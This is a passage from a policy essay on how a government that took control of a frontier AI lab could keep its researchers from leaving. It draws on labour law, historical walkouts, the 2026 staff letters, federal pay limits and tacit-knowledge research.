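However, a takeover could offend many more people than the dismissal of one executive did. OpenAI's directors did not propose to change what its researchers worked on, whereas a government might redirect models to military use, exclude foreign staff from sensitive projects or stop research that people had joined the lab to do. If such changes made staying worth 30 points less, the tipping point with a block would fall from 55 to 27 percent, slightly below the point for OpenAI's staff with Microsoft's offer available. The changes would then cancel out what the government gained by blocking the joint move.

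Some employees, however, might support a takeover for patriotic reasons, or because they thought the next model was dangerous. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could unite around one simple demand, and Noam Brown, a researcher there, wrote that the crisis was "not a civil war". A takeover might divide a lab's staff, and people who don't know what their colleagues want are less likely to leave together. A government would probably do better to explain its reasons on the first day and accept some argument than to say as little as OpenAI's directors did.

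Wealth has also strengthened the position of some staff since 2023, when many at OpenAI were waiting for a share sale that would turn their paper profits into cash. Staff who have since sold shares can afford to leave without a new employer, and an official's offer of a bonus will mean less to them. If the value of leaving alone under a block rises from 40 points to 60, the model's tipping point falls from 55 to 36 percent.

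The company that offers to hire the staff would gain influence too. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, yet Nadella and Scott commented on candidates for it during the talks. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. He testified that OpenAI had asked for his views and could have ignored them. That is true, but Microsoft stood ready to hire OpenAI's staff when OpenAI asked. If staff threatened to leave a lab that a government had just taken over, the government might end up negotiating with a cloud company over who should run it.

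OpenAI now has about 4,500 employees, nearly six times as many as in 2023. At that size, the model's lower tipping point would be almost 1,300 people, too many to all know one another, and any single company would find a mass transfer harder to absorb. Matching the employees' shares would also cost far more. Luciano-Adams puts OpenAI's May 2026 valuation at $852 billion, roughly ten times the valuation in the 2023 share sale.

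But a rival would need only the researchers and engineers who would be hardest to replace, not all 4,500 employees. These specialists still work in groups small enough that everyone knows who is thinking of leaving. In a team of 20, six people are enough to reach the 29 percent tipping point, and losing the whole team would add less than half a percentage point to the company-wide resignation rate.

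## Preparing for a walkout: what happened when states lost skilled staff

A government that had just taken over a lab would want to keep specialists like these, but in the United States it couldn't simply order them to stay.

### What the law lets a state demand

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Court described the right to change employers as a worker's main defense against bad conditions. A court can award damages for a broken employment contract, but it won't order the employee to do the work.

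The main exception is military conscription, which the Court upheld in 1918. In May 1946, days after seizing the coal mines, President Truman asked Congress for power to draft striking railroad workers into the Army. The House agreed by 306 votes to 13, but the strike ended and the Senate rejected the proposal. Congress could presumably try something similar with AI researchers. A draft would make them come to work, but jhallard points out that no government can compel people to try their best. In his scenario, the staff of a coerced lab work fewer late nights, write to each other more formally and document their decisions to protect themselves.

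The law treats strikes differently from resignations. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a president can ask a court to halt, for up to 80 days, a strike that endangers national health or safety. But under the same act, an individual who quits isn't on strike, and no court can force them to work. If a whole team resigned together as a bargaining tactic, a judge might call it a strike. If the government made the staff federal employees, they couldn't lawfully strike at all, but they could still resign.

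California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also lets people who resign join a rival. State law has voided most non-compete agreements since 1872, and since 2024 it has explicitly covered agreements signed elsewhere. Rival labs that agreed not to hire a seized lab's staff would normally break antitrust law. Congress could override these rules, but staff would learn of the bill before it passed and could leave first.

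Employees still have a duty of secrecy after they resign. An employee who takes code, training data or model weights to a new job risks a lawsuit and prison. But the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't let a judge block someone from taking a job merely because of what they know, and California's courts take a similar view. A researcher can therefore take general skills to a competitor but not the recipe for a particular training run. This restriction is hard to enforce, because someone who remembers which experiments failed can avoid repeating them without telling anybody. People with security clearances have a lifelong duty to protect classified information, but a researcher who doesn't want that duty can refuse the clearance.

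### Four states that lost their experts

A state can't rule out a walkout, so it has to plan for one. Four governments lost much of a skilled workforce in the 20th or early 21st century, with very different results.

| Case | Who left | Who replaced them | How fast | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal, 1956 | Most of the foreign pilots | The remaining pilots, then recruits from several countries | The same night | Close to normal within about a week |
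| Abadan refinery, 1951 | Almost all the British technicians | Iranian staff | Months, for local needs only | National crude output fell about 95 percent by 1952, largely for lack of buyers |
| US air traffic control, 1981 | 11,345 strikers, whom the government fired | Supervisors, nonstrikers and military controllers | The same day, but full replacement took years | Roughly three-quarters of flights within days |
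| Venezuela's state oil company, 2002–03 | About 18,000 people, nearly half the staff | Loyal employees, retirees, contractors and soldiers | Two to four months | About 3 million barrels a day fell to a few hundred thousand, then recovered to about 2.5 million |

When Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company on July 26, 1956, its decree threatened employees with prison if they left without permission. The pilots who guided ships through the canal stayed for seven weeks while Britain advised them to remain. After that advice ended, 93 of them walked out at midnight on September 14. One British captain said, "We cannot work with a gun in our backs." Egypt let them go. Time's *Nasser Reacts* counted 65 pilots remaining, only 33 of them experienced on the canal. Another count puts the number of foreign pilots who left at 165, perhaps because it includes people who had already gone.

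Traffic through the Suez Canal hardly fell after the walkout, although Britain and France had tried to overload the canal by sending extra ships. Time's *Under New Management* reported that 301 ships had passed through in about a week, close to the usual rate of 40 a day. Egypt kept the canal open largely by tripling the pilots' workload. Before the seizure, about 200 pilots had shared this traffic, each making the equivalent of one full trip every five days. After the walkout, an Egyptian pilot, Ibrahim el Shiaty, was making his third full-length trip in five days. If all 65 pilots had kept up that pace, they could have taken 39 ships a day.

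Only seven of the available pilots were qualified to handle big ships under the old company's standards. For a few days Egypt cut the number of daily convoys from three to two, and it let some captains steer their own ships through. Insurers more than doubled their rates. But the weather was good, and 50 to 60 volunteers were soon in training. Hansard (1958) reports that in May 1958 a British member of Parliament asked why more ships were using the canal than before the pilots left, and the minister didn't dispute that this was so.

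**Abadan.** In 1951 Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's operations, including the world's largest refinery, at Abadan. Time's *Iran's Oil* (1951) put the company's output at 700,000 barrels a day and the refinery's capacity at 500,000. British negotiators insisted that only British technicians could run the refinery and that these technicians would work only under British management, according to the CIA's *Current Outlook in Iran*.

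The technicians left in stages. By late August only 360 British employees remained in the country, as a skeleton staff at the refinery, according to Papers Past's *Withdrawal of Britons*. In September the prime minister, Mossadegh, expelled them because they had not agreed to work for the new national company, and gave them a week to prepare to leave (*Text of Premier Mossadegh's Order*, 1951).

Iran had few senior people to take over. Jefroudi (2017), in *If I deserve it, it should be paid to me*, traces the problem to the 1901 concession, which reserved ordinary jobs for Iranians but exempted technical staff, from the manager down to the foremen. Iranian governments had complained for years that the company kept Iranians out of senior posts. In August 1951, an aide to Mossadegh expected Iran to produce crude oil by itself but perhaps refine only a little for local use, according to *Oil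 Refinery in Abadan* (Papers Past).

The collapse in output is weak evidence of whether he was right, because Iran couldn't sell the oil. Britain threatened buyers with legal action, and the major oil companies boycotted Iranian oil. The State Department's *Probable Developments in Iran Through 1953* adds that tankers were scarce and that other countries had already replaced the lost Iranian crude. The world had not fully replaced Abadan's refining capacity, however. The boycott probably explains most of the fall in crude production, while the loss of staff would have mattered more at the refinery if customers had come back. They came back only after the coup of 1953, when a consortium of the major oil companies took over the British company's dominant position, as *Resource Imperialism and Resistance* recounts.

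In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, which was illegal because they were federal employees. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and fired the 11,345 who didn't. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a plan ready. It put supervisors back at the radar screens, borrowed military controllers and told airlines to cut peak flights at the busiest airports by about half. The system worked with far fewer people because it handled fewer aircraft. The FAA needed years to rebuild a fully trained workforce. The fired controllers had few other places to use their skills, and many tried to get their old jobs back.

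Managers and staff of Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, joined a national strike against President Hugo Chávez in December 2002. Tankers stopped loading, storage filled up and operators shut down wells. The joint venture that ran PDVSA's computer systems also stopped work, so replacement crews had to run some equipment by hand. By the spring of 2003 most production was back, although outside estimates of output were lower than the government's.

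The slower damage is harder to measure. PDVSA lost many of its geologists, engineers and planners, and some of them went on to help expand oil production in Colombia. Venezuela's output declined in later years. The loss of so much expertise must have contributed, but nobody can say how much, because the government was also spending oil revenue that the company needed for maintenance, and US sanctions came later.

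### What an AI developer could do without its staff

Several things helped the states that coped. The work followed standard procedures, so a pilot from Germany's Kiel Canal or a military air traffic controller could learn the local rules. Trained substitutes were available. Egypt had seven weeks to look for more pilots, and the FAA had made its plan before the strike. Customers put up with worse service, mostly because the alternatives, sailing around Africa or driving, were slow. Iran's customers, by contrast, could buy oil elsewhere.

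An AI developer has some of these advantages in serving its existing models. Much of the daily work follows written instructions, and software already does some of it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models through their own cloud platforms, so some of their engineers know part of the job. The state could also reduce the load, as the FAA did, by limiting how many requests each customer makes, suspending free accounts and reserving capacity for hospitals and government agencies. A developer with half its operators might keep a basic service running for months.

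The AI developer would still need its equivalent of the seven pilots who could handle big ships. A service can have plenty of people who can restart a server but only two who understand why responses have become slow across a whole cluster, and a headcount would not show this difference. Before taking control, or in the first days afterwards, officials should ask who fixed each of the last 20 serious faults. If the same few names keep appearing, the state most needs to persuade those people to stay.

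Research has almost none of the same protection. Frontier labs have no well-defined recipe for producing an advanced model, jhallard writes, and the goal keeps changing. Researchers at other labs could serve as replacements, but they would have to leave good jobs to join a team whose members had just left in protest. Training newcomers is possible but slow, and rivals keep improving in the meantime. Lower-quality work is not much use either. Ships have no other canal to use even if it takes only two convoys a day, but customers have little reason to wait for a lab whose new model is clearly worse than its rivals.

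The oil cases suggest that the loss of researchers takes longer to show than the loss of operating staff. PDVSA's replacements could restart many wells because earlier staff had already found the oil and drilled for it. Running a finished AI model is similar, while research is closer to finding the next oil field. A government could therefore see the service recover within weeks and wrongly conclude that the lab could still develop new models.

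Some of a lab's researchers are probably less essential than they think. The claim that a lab can't manage without them comes mostly from people who work in labs or used to, just as Britain's claims about the canal came from people who wanted to keep control of it. But a state that assumes it can manage without them will find out whether it was right only after they have gone. It might not get the seven weeks that Egypt had, because most California employees can resign without notice. Much of its preparation would therefore consist of giving people a reason to stay long enough for others to learn their jobs.

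### What staff asked for in 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War produced the best recent evidence of what AI staff object to. In late February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their companies to keep refusing to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

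The joint letter from Google and OpenAI employees gained signatures quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on February 27. A day later the letter had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the total eventually reached nearly a thousand.

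More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*). Unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft urged those companies to refuse too (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, 2026). In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Nolan (2026) called the filing unusual because they worked for Anthropic's rivals (*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). In April, over 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified military work (Miller, *Tech Workers Urge Google to Withhold AI from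 Military Use*, 2026).

The staff got little of what they asked for. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk anyway. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department around the time the first letter came out, although Sam Altman said it included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google signed a new Pentagon contract, though in 2018 it had backed out of Project Maven, a program to analyze drone footage, after employees protested and several resigned. Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the staff now had much less leverage.

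None of this predicts how many people would resign after a takeover. The signatories were asking their employers to take a position, not announcing that they would resign. The 93 who signed from OpenAI are about 2 percent of its present staff, whereas 97 percent of staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. But the low count isn't reassuring, because most of the signatories were supporting another company in a dispute that hadn't changed their own work, and a takeover would change it directly.

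The letters are more useful as a guide to the terms their signatories want. Domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons come up repeatedly, which suggests that a state could reassure many people with a few specific promises. Dean's involvement also shows that the objections reach the top of a research organization, where one person's departure can matter more than many signatures.

### What a state can offer besides money

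The state could give staff a say over forbidden uses by listing the uses it rules out and agreeing not to change the list without the consent of a panel that staff elect. This would meet the demands in the letters most directly, but it could also deny the state what it took over the lab to get. The Department of War fought Anthropic for months over two restrictions, so they evidently mattered a great deal to that government. A weaker version would give the panel 30 days' notice of any change and a right to object publicly. The state might then face some delay and embarrassment, but officials would still make the decision, and staff would value the arrangement less.

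**Freedom to publish.** Many researchers care about credit from their peers, and published work also helps them find their next job. Rivals can read it too, but a six-month delay would considerably reduce what they gain, because other developers would have worked out some of the results by then. The state could exclude weapons-related findings and details of how to train more efficiently, and permit nearly everything about making models safe. This is probably the easiest concession for the state to make during a custodial freeze, when the lab is training no new models whose methods it needs to hide.

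Officials could promise to keep a lab's research director and team leaders for a year. The same person would still decide which ideas get computing time, and researchers would be less likely to suspect that an official with no technical background had taken over. But during that year the state could not remove a manager who was slowly obstructing it. The promise would also give those leaders more power, since each could threaten to resign and undo its benefit. A government should therefore avoid relying on one famous founder alone for continuity.

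**A fixed end date** could persuade staff to stay even if officials changed nothing else. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employee would need an extra $20,000 a month to make up for working under state control, and that changing jobs would cost them the equivalent of $150,000 in lost shares and disruption. Staying makes sense if the takeover will end within seven and a half months (150,000 divided by 20,000). With no end date, the same employee might as well leave now.

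Setting a date weakens the state's bargaining power. Owners and managers who dislike its policies can wait until the date passes, and projects that need two years won't start. A date also makes no sense if the purpose is to keep a dangerous model off the market until someone can make it safe. In that case the state could promise to decide by a certain day and give its reasons, but staff would remember cases like British Steel, where ministers missed their own deadline by about a year.

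The state could give employees the right to refuse certain work, such as weapons development, without losing pay or promotion. It would give up less than it seems to, because someone who strongly objects can resign anyway. Letting that person move to another project means losing their help only on weapons. The loss is much greater when a project needs a particular specialist who refuses, because officials then have to find a substitute, wait or drop the project. Officials also need to keep refusals confidential, or managers will find quieter ways to punish employees who refuse.

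Staff would have good reason to doubt any of these promises, since the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions within months of signing an agreement with it. The government would need to offer more than a press release from the new administrator. It could write the terms into employment contracts and let an arbitrator outside the controlling agency decide disputes and order compensation. Staff might believe such an arrangement because it would make it harder for officials to change course in an emergency, though officials would resist it for the same reason.

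## Keeping pay competitive under government control

Staff who believed these promises would still compare their pay with rivals' offers. Most pay at a frontier lab comes as shares, which a takeover can make nearly worthless in a day. Under US law, few federal employers can make up the loss in cash.

### What staff earn now

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026. That is $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Share awards made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's total (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). At that rate, each employee receives an average of about $830,000 a year in shares, and everything else, including benefits and payroll taxes, costs about $450,000. Base salaries for senior software engineers range from $320,000 to $405,000 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s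 potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

OpenAI pays even more in shares, an average of $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that these awards equaled 46 percent of the company's revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent among 18 technology companies. In August 2025, OpenAI also gave research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, CTech reported.

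The company averages include lawyers and sales staff, and the best-known researchers get far more. In 2025 Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and a strong share price. He refused but joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

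Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Fore (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that its employees held about $232 billion at that price, an average of $44 million each. This excludes the seven founders, who have about $20 billion each. In *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*, Firoz (2026) counts all but about 200 of the staff as millionaires on paper.

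Much of this wealth comes from growth after the company awarded the shares. In February, Anthropic was arranging for some staff to sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). The November listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Ignoring dilution from newly issued shares, an award worth $1 million in February was worth about $4.3 million by November, or nearly $1.1 million a year if spread over four years. A new $1 million award from a rival, also spread over four years, would pay $250,000 a year, so the employee would give up about $820,000 a year by leaving.

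### What happens to shares in a takeover

Technology companies usually deliver stock awards in installments, often over four years. Employees own the shares in each installment once it vests. If they resign, they keep those shares but lose the unvested ones, which gives them a reason to stay.

Staff who can't yet sell their vested shares don't have the same reason to stay as staff whose shares haven't vested. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results, but they can work somewhere else while they wait for those dates.

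Most of Anthropic's staff probably have a lot of unvested stock. The company had five times as many employees in September 2026 as at the end of 2024, so at least four in five joined after 2024. On a four-year schedule with equal installments, none of them would have received half of their first award by then. A state's treatment of unvested shares would therefore affect most of the workforce.

If the state issues orders or appoints an administrator, employees' shares still exist and keep vesting, but they may be worth very little. Fannie Mae's share price fell from about $7 to less than $1 on the first trading day after the government took control in September 2008. The rescue agreement also stopped the company from issuing new shares without the Treasury's consent, so it couldn't easily make up the loss by granting employees more shares.

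Full ownership would end the old awards, and the takeover law would have to replace them. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. That covers vested shares, but an unvested award is a promise that depends on continued employment, and a court might value it at much less or at nothing. Congress could let all the awards vest at once, which would be generous but would remove a financial reason for staff to stay. Canceling the awards would do the same and also give staff a grievance. The best option for continuity is probably to convert each award into a fixed cash sum, paid on the old vesting dates.

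Even that conversion removes any chance of further growth, which a rival's shares would still offer. Higher salaries don't offer that chance either, and officials can cut them the following year. For the average Anthropic employee, a raise would need to replace about $830,000 a year in share awards at their accounting cost, and more at their current value.

### What US law allows

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, stops at $197,200 in 2026. Senior executives and some senior scientists can earn up to $228,000. An agency can add a retention incentive of 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management. But an employee can receive no more than $253,100 in one year, or $292,300 for some senior staff, and the agency pays any excess the next year.

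Congress has made exceptions for scarce skills. The Department of Homeland Security can pay a few cybersecurity specialists about $380,000, and doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs can generally earn up to $400,000, the same as the president's salary. Agencies can get permission to pay $253,100 for up to 800 critical posts across the government, and the president can approve higher salaries for these posts in writing, with no statutory maximum. A president could therefore, in theory, approve $10 million salaries for 300 AI researchers, but would have to defend each one.

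Each legal form sets a different limit.

| Legal form | Who limits pay | Limit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government department | Congress, through civil service law | Usually $197,200 to $253,100 | Staff may also have to sell their shares |
| Government corporation | Congress, through the corporation's charter | Whatever the charter allows | Congress has to pass the charter |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | The agency, by refusing to reimburse high pay | $671,000 per person in 2025, with exceptions for scarce specialists | The government generally won't reimburse pay tied to a share price |
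| Conservatorship | The administrator | No general ceiling at the start | Congress can impose one later |

A department also has a problem with staff who own shares. It is a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects a company they own stock in, unless they get a waiver or qualify for an exemption. One exemption covers up to $15,000 of a listed company's shares, which is 180 shares at Anthropic's offer price. Another law bars outsiders from topping up a federal salary, so a foundation or a friendly investor couldn't make up the difference in pay.

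Government corporations vary widely in how freely they can set pay. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, sets pay by comparison with other utilities, and its chief executive has made around $10 million in some recent years. Federal law limits pay at the Postal Service to levels close to the limits for senior officials. The Authority still faces political pressure over pay. In 2020 President Trump removed two of its directors and attacked the chief executive's pay, though his main complaint was about outsourcing jobs.

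The limit on contractor pay applies only to what the government reimburses, so a contractor can pay more out of its own profits. An agency head can also exempt scientists and engineers whose skills the government needs. This exemption is promising for an AI lab because it already exists and the researchers would stay outside the civil service. But the contractor would need an agency head willing to approve exemptions for hundreds of people paid many times the normal limit.

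Conservatorship, the legal name for the administration of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, lets the company keep its bank account, so the administrator can start paying retention money within days. But Congress would have to pass a new law to allow this for AI companies, and that law could limit pay.

### Pay at Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI shows how much a government department can pay without special legislation. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff total pay of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top grade, a technical allowance of £76,230 more than doubled the civil service salary of £68,770. The maximum is roughly $190,000, or about 15 percent of Anthropic's average annual cost per employee.

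The institute has nonetheless recruited well. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Some capable people will evidently take a large pay cut to do public work they believe in.

AISI's staff chose to accept lower pay to join a new public institute whose mission is to test and secure AI. A government that seized a lab would be asking thousands of employees to accept a pay cut they hadn't chosen, perhaps for work they opposed. AISI also doesn't have to beat OpenAI to the next model. Its experience is some evidence that a government could staff a custodial freeze with a small research program, but much weaker evidence that it could staff continued development.

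### How AIG's bonuses became a political crisis

In September 2008 the US government rescued AIG, a giant insurer, and took a stake of almost 80 percent. AIG's Financial Products unit had made many of the trades that led to the rescue and still had a huge portfolio to close down. Early in 2008, AIG had promised the unit's staff retention payments. In March 2009 it paid about $165 million to some 400 people.

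The AIG bonuses were roughly a tenth of 1 percent of the public aid then committed to the company, but they caused a national uproar. Government lawyers had concluded that the bonus contracts were binding. Within days the House voted 328 to 93 for a 90 percent tax on bonuses at heavily subsidized companies, but the Senate never passed it. Edward Liddy, the chief executive the government had brought in, asked anyone who had received more than $100,000 to return at least half.

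The payments were also a poor retention tool. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, found that 73 people had received $1 million or more and that 11 of them had already left. The political reaction then led at least one of those who remained to resign. Jake DeSantis, an executive who said he had nothing to do with the ruinous trades, wrote in an open letter in The New York Times that he was leaving because he felt the company and elected officials had betrayed the staff.

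Still, the unit didn't collapse, and it cut its derivatives portfolio by about 40 percent in 2009. Later that year Kenneth Feinberg, who oversaw pay at rescued companies for the Treasury, sharply reduced cash pay for top executives at AIG and six other firms. AIG's general counsel resigned over the limits, but the Treasury reported in March 2010 that about 85 percent of the executives whose pay he had set were still in their jobs.

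This is weak evidence that pay limits are harmless. Financial firms were hardly hiring in 2009, and people who expected deep cuts could have left before Feinberg announced them. AI researchers in 2026 have much better job options elsewhere. High pay at a state-controlled AI developer would probably provoke a similar political backlash, since the AIG payments averaged only about $410,000 and still led the House to vote for a punitive tax.

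### Pay limits at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The government controlled these two companies for much longer, and it changed its approach to pay several times. After the takeover, their regulator approved about $210 million in retention payments for some 7,600 employees. In 2009 it approved packages of up to $6 million for the chief executives. By late 2011 members of Congress were attacking executive bonuses, and in 2012 a new law banned them for senior executives while the companies remained under government control. The chief executives appointed that year each received $600,000.

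In 2015 the regulator tried to raise the limit on chief executives' pay to about $4 million, but Congress restored the $600,000 limit within months. The companies then got around it by appointing presidents who earned more than $3 million and took over many of the chief executives' duties. In 2019 the regulator's inspector general concluded that the regulator had approved arrangements that circumvented the law.

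The record on departures is mixed. Freddie Mac's first chief executive under government control left after six months, and the leaders of both Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae announced their departures between October 2011 and January 2012, during the argument over bonuses. Their successors, Donald Layton at Freddie Mac and Timothy Mayopoulos at Fannie Mae, each stayed for more than six years on the lower pay, though Layton was a retired bank executive who could afford it.

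Both companies kept financing American mortgages throughout and returned to profit in 2012. Much of that work was routine, so it could continue despite some turnover. The frequent changes to pay are more worrying for an AI lab. A researcher deciding whether to stay for three years needs to know what the pay will be in the third year, which nobody at Fannie Mae could have known.

### Retention tools and how they fail

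A cash retention payment is the simplest tool, and its effect depends heavily on the payment date. An employee who gets $10 million after each full year would lose that year's payment by quitting a few weeks early, but could quit the day after payment without losing anything already earned. If the whole team is paid on the same date, its members can easily leave together right afterward. Giving each of them a different payment date would make this harder.

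Since January 2026, California has largely prohibited contracts that make workers repay money when they quit, with an exception for some signing bonuses. A lab there would therefore have to pay retention bonuses after staff have stayed, and staff would have to trust the government to pay. Whether a bonus is repayable or deferred, a rival can defeat it by compensating a recruit for the lost payment.

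Units that track a notional share price could again give employees the prospect of gaining as the company grows in value. The company credits an employee with, say, 10,000 units and later pays their value in cash. That value may be unclear after a takeover. The shares may no longer trade, and an appraiser would then have to guess what the company would be worth in private hands. If the shares still trade, officials can move the price with a single announcement. Under a freeze on developing new models, the units would lose value as the existing models aged.

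AIG found a partial solution in 2010, when it paid some staff in units whose value followed a mix of 80 percent AIG debt and 20 percent AIG shares. The debt made the units steadier but limited the gain. An AI lab could instead tie pay to an index of its rivals' share prices, which would keep it close to what employees could earn by leaving. But then staff would profit when a competitor overtook their lab, and there would be no limit on what the public might owe if AI shares rose sharply.

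Milestone bonuses pay out when the team reaches a target, such as a new model that passes a set of tests. A large payment would give staff a reason to tune the model to those tests, or to play down a safety problem just before a release. A bonus for correctly deciding to stop would help, but officials would find it hard to define a correct decision in advance. Staff may also leave once they reach a milestone. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch delayed his departure until the company had launched its Muse models and assistant. A state should expect similar departures after any big release and have the next project ready beforehand.

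Finally, the state could buy out old shares over several years and pay each installment only to people who are still at the lab. This works only for unvested awards. Employees already own their vested shares, so a court would probably see a requirement to keep working for the money as an unfair taking. The state could instead offer people who stay a premium above the fair price. That would be lawful but expensive, since even a 10 percent premium would come to more than $10 million for some staff.

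### What it would cost

Paying 300 key people $10 million a year each would cost a government $3 billion a year. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion on its commitments, mainly for compute, in the year after September 2026 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). The table compares several options with that $69.8 billion.

| Option | Cost | Compared with $69.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 300 people at $250,000 a year | $75 million a year | 0.1% |
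| 300 people at $10 million a year | $3 billion a year | 4% |
| Replacing all share awards at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $4.4 billion a year | 6% |
| Buying $100 million of shares from each of 300 people | $30 billion, once | 43% |
| Buying all the shares of non-founder staff at $83 | $232 billion, once | 3.3 times |

The first row is close to what the federal pay ceiling allows. The second costs about $2.9 billion more, which the lab could probably pay from its own funds for some time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before it went public. Cape Fear Advisors report that it also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching donations in the third quarter alone.

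The money for yearly retention payments exists. Getting the authority to spend it, and keeping that authority after newspapers publish the figures, would be harder. Each of the 300 would earn 25 times the president's salary and about 24 times the average AIG payment. The government would do better to ask Congress for a written exemption, with a fixed total and a fixed number of years, before the first payment. That would cause an argument at the start, when some staff might still be willing to wait for the outcome.

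The last two rows are different because buying existing shares would be very expensive for the government as well as politically difficult. The government could avoid most of the expense by leaving the shares with their owners, as the US government did at Fannie Mae, but staff who hold shares would then lose money if the price fell.

### Staff who are already rich

Fore (2026) reports in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* that 598 of Anthropic's non-founder employees had at least $100 million each at the offer price. That is one employee in nine, and the group probably includes many of the early researchers a government would most want to keep.

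A payment of $10 million leaves roughly $5 million after tax in California. That more than triples the wealth of a recent recruit who has $2 million. Someone with $100 million gets only 5 percent richer, and could earn nearly as much from investments without working for an administrator they dislike. The payment might still persuade a rich employee who was undecided, but is unlikely to persuade one who objects to the work.

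Rich researchers can also leave for reasons other than pay. In August 2026, Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers left Google to found an AI company, according to 凤凰网. Early the next month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI companies were racing to build something they might not be able to control. Retention payments don't give researchers their own company or address such fears.

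But wealth can also make it easier to work for the government. Layton could run Freddie Mac for $600,000, and Liddy took a salary of $1 at AIG. Sam Altman had no shares in OpenAI and a salary of $76,000, according to Fortune (2026), so he presumably worked there for reasons other than money. People who don't need money can stay for low pay if they want the job, and the non-financial terms matter most to them.

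Anthropic has tried to find out which of its recruits are like this. According to Fore, it asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. A custodial freeze could create almost the same situation, and polite interview answers are a poor guide to how people would act in it.

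A government should therefore not offer all 300 the same $10 million. The money would be most useful for keeping people who have scarce knowledge but joined too recently to be rich. Early employees would probably care more about getting a fair price for the shares they already own and about who decides what they work on. The founders have another reason to care about that price, because they have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Protecting those gifts might do more to win their cooperation than offering them a bonus.

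## Keeping key people and unwritten knowledge

A government that wants to spend its retention money on people with scarce knowledge can't identify them from the lab's files alone. Research on other technical fields gives some idea of how hard such knowledge is to rebuild and how much a team loses when a member leaves.

### Lasers that wouldn't work from a diagram

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins began visiting British physicists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had first run in 1968 and announced two years later. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days. But *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although much had been published by then. The successful laboratories had visited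 or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or taken on somebody from it. Four of the 12 links through which the knowledge spread involved a person moving for a long period.

In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins later explained one common failure. The circuit diagram was accurate but didn't show where to put the parts, so a physicist working from it would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

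Even the successful builders often didn't know which details mattered. One builder told Collins he had four theories of how his laser worked, which all contradicted one another. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a second laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American team had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, both with complete success. Collins thought that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

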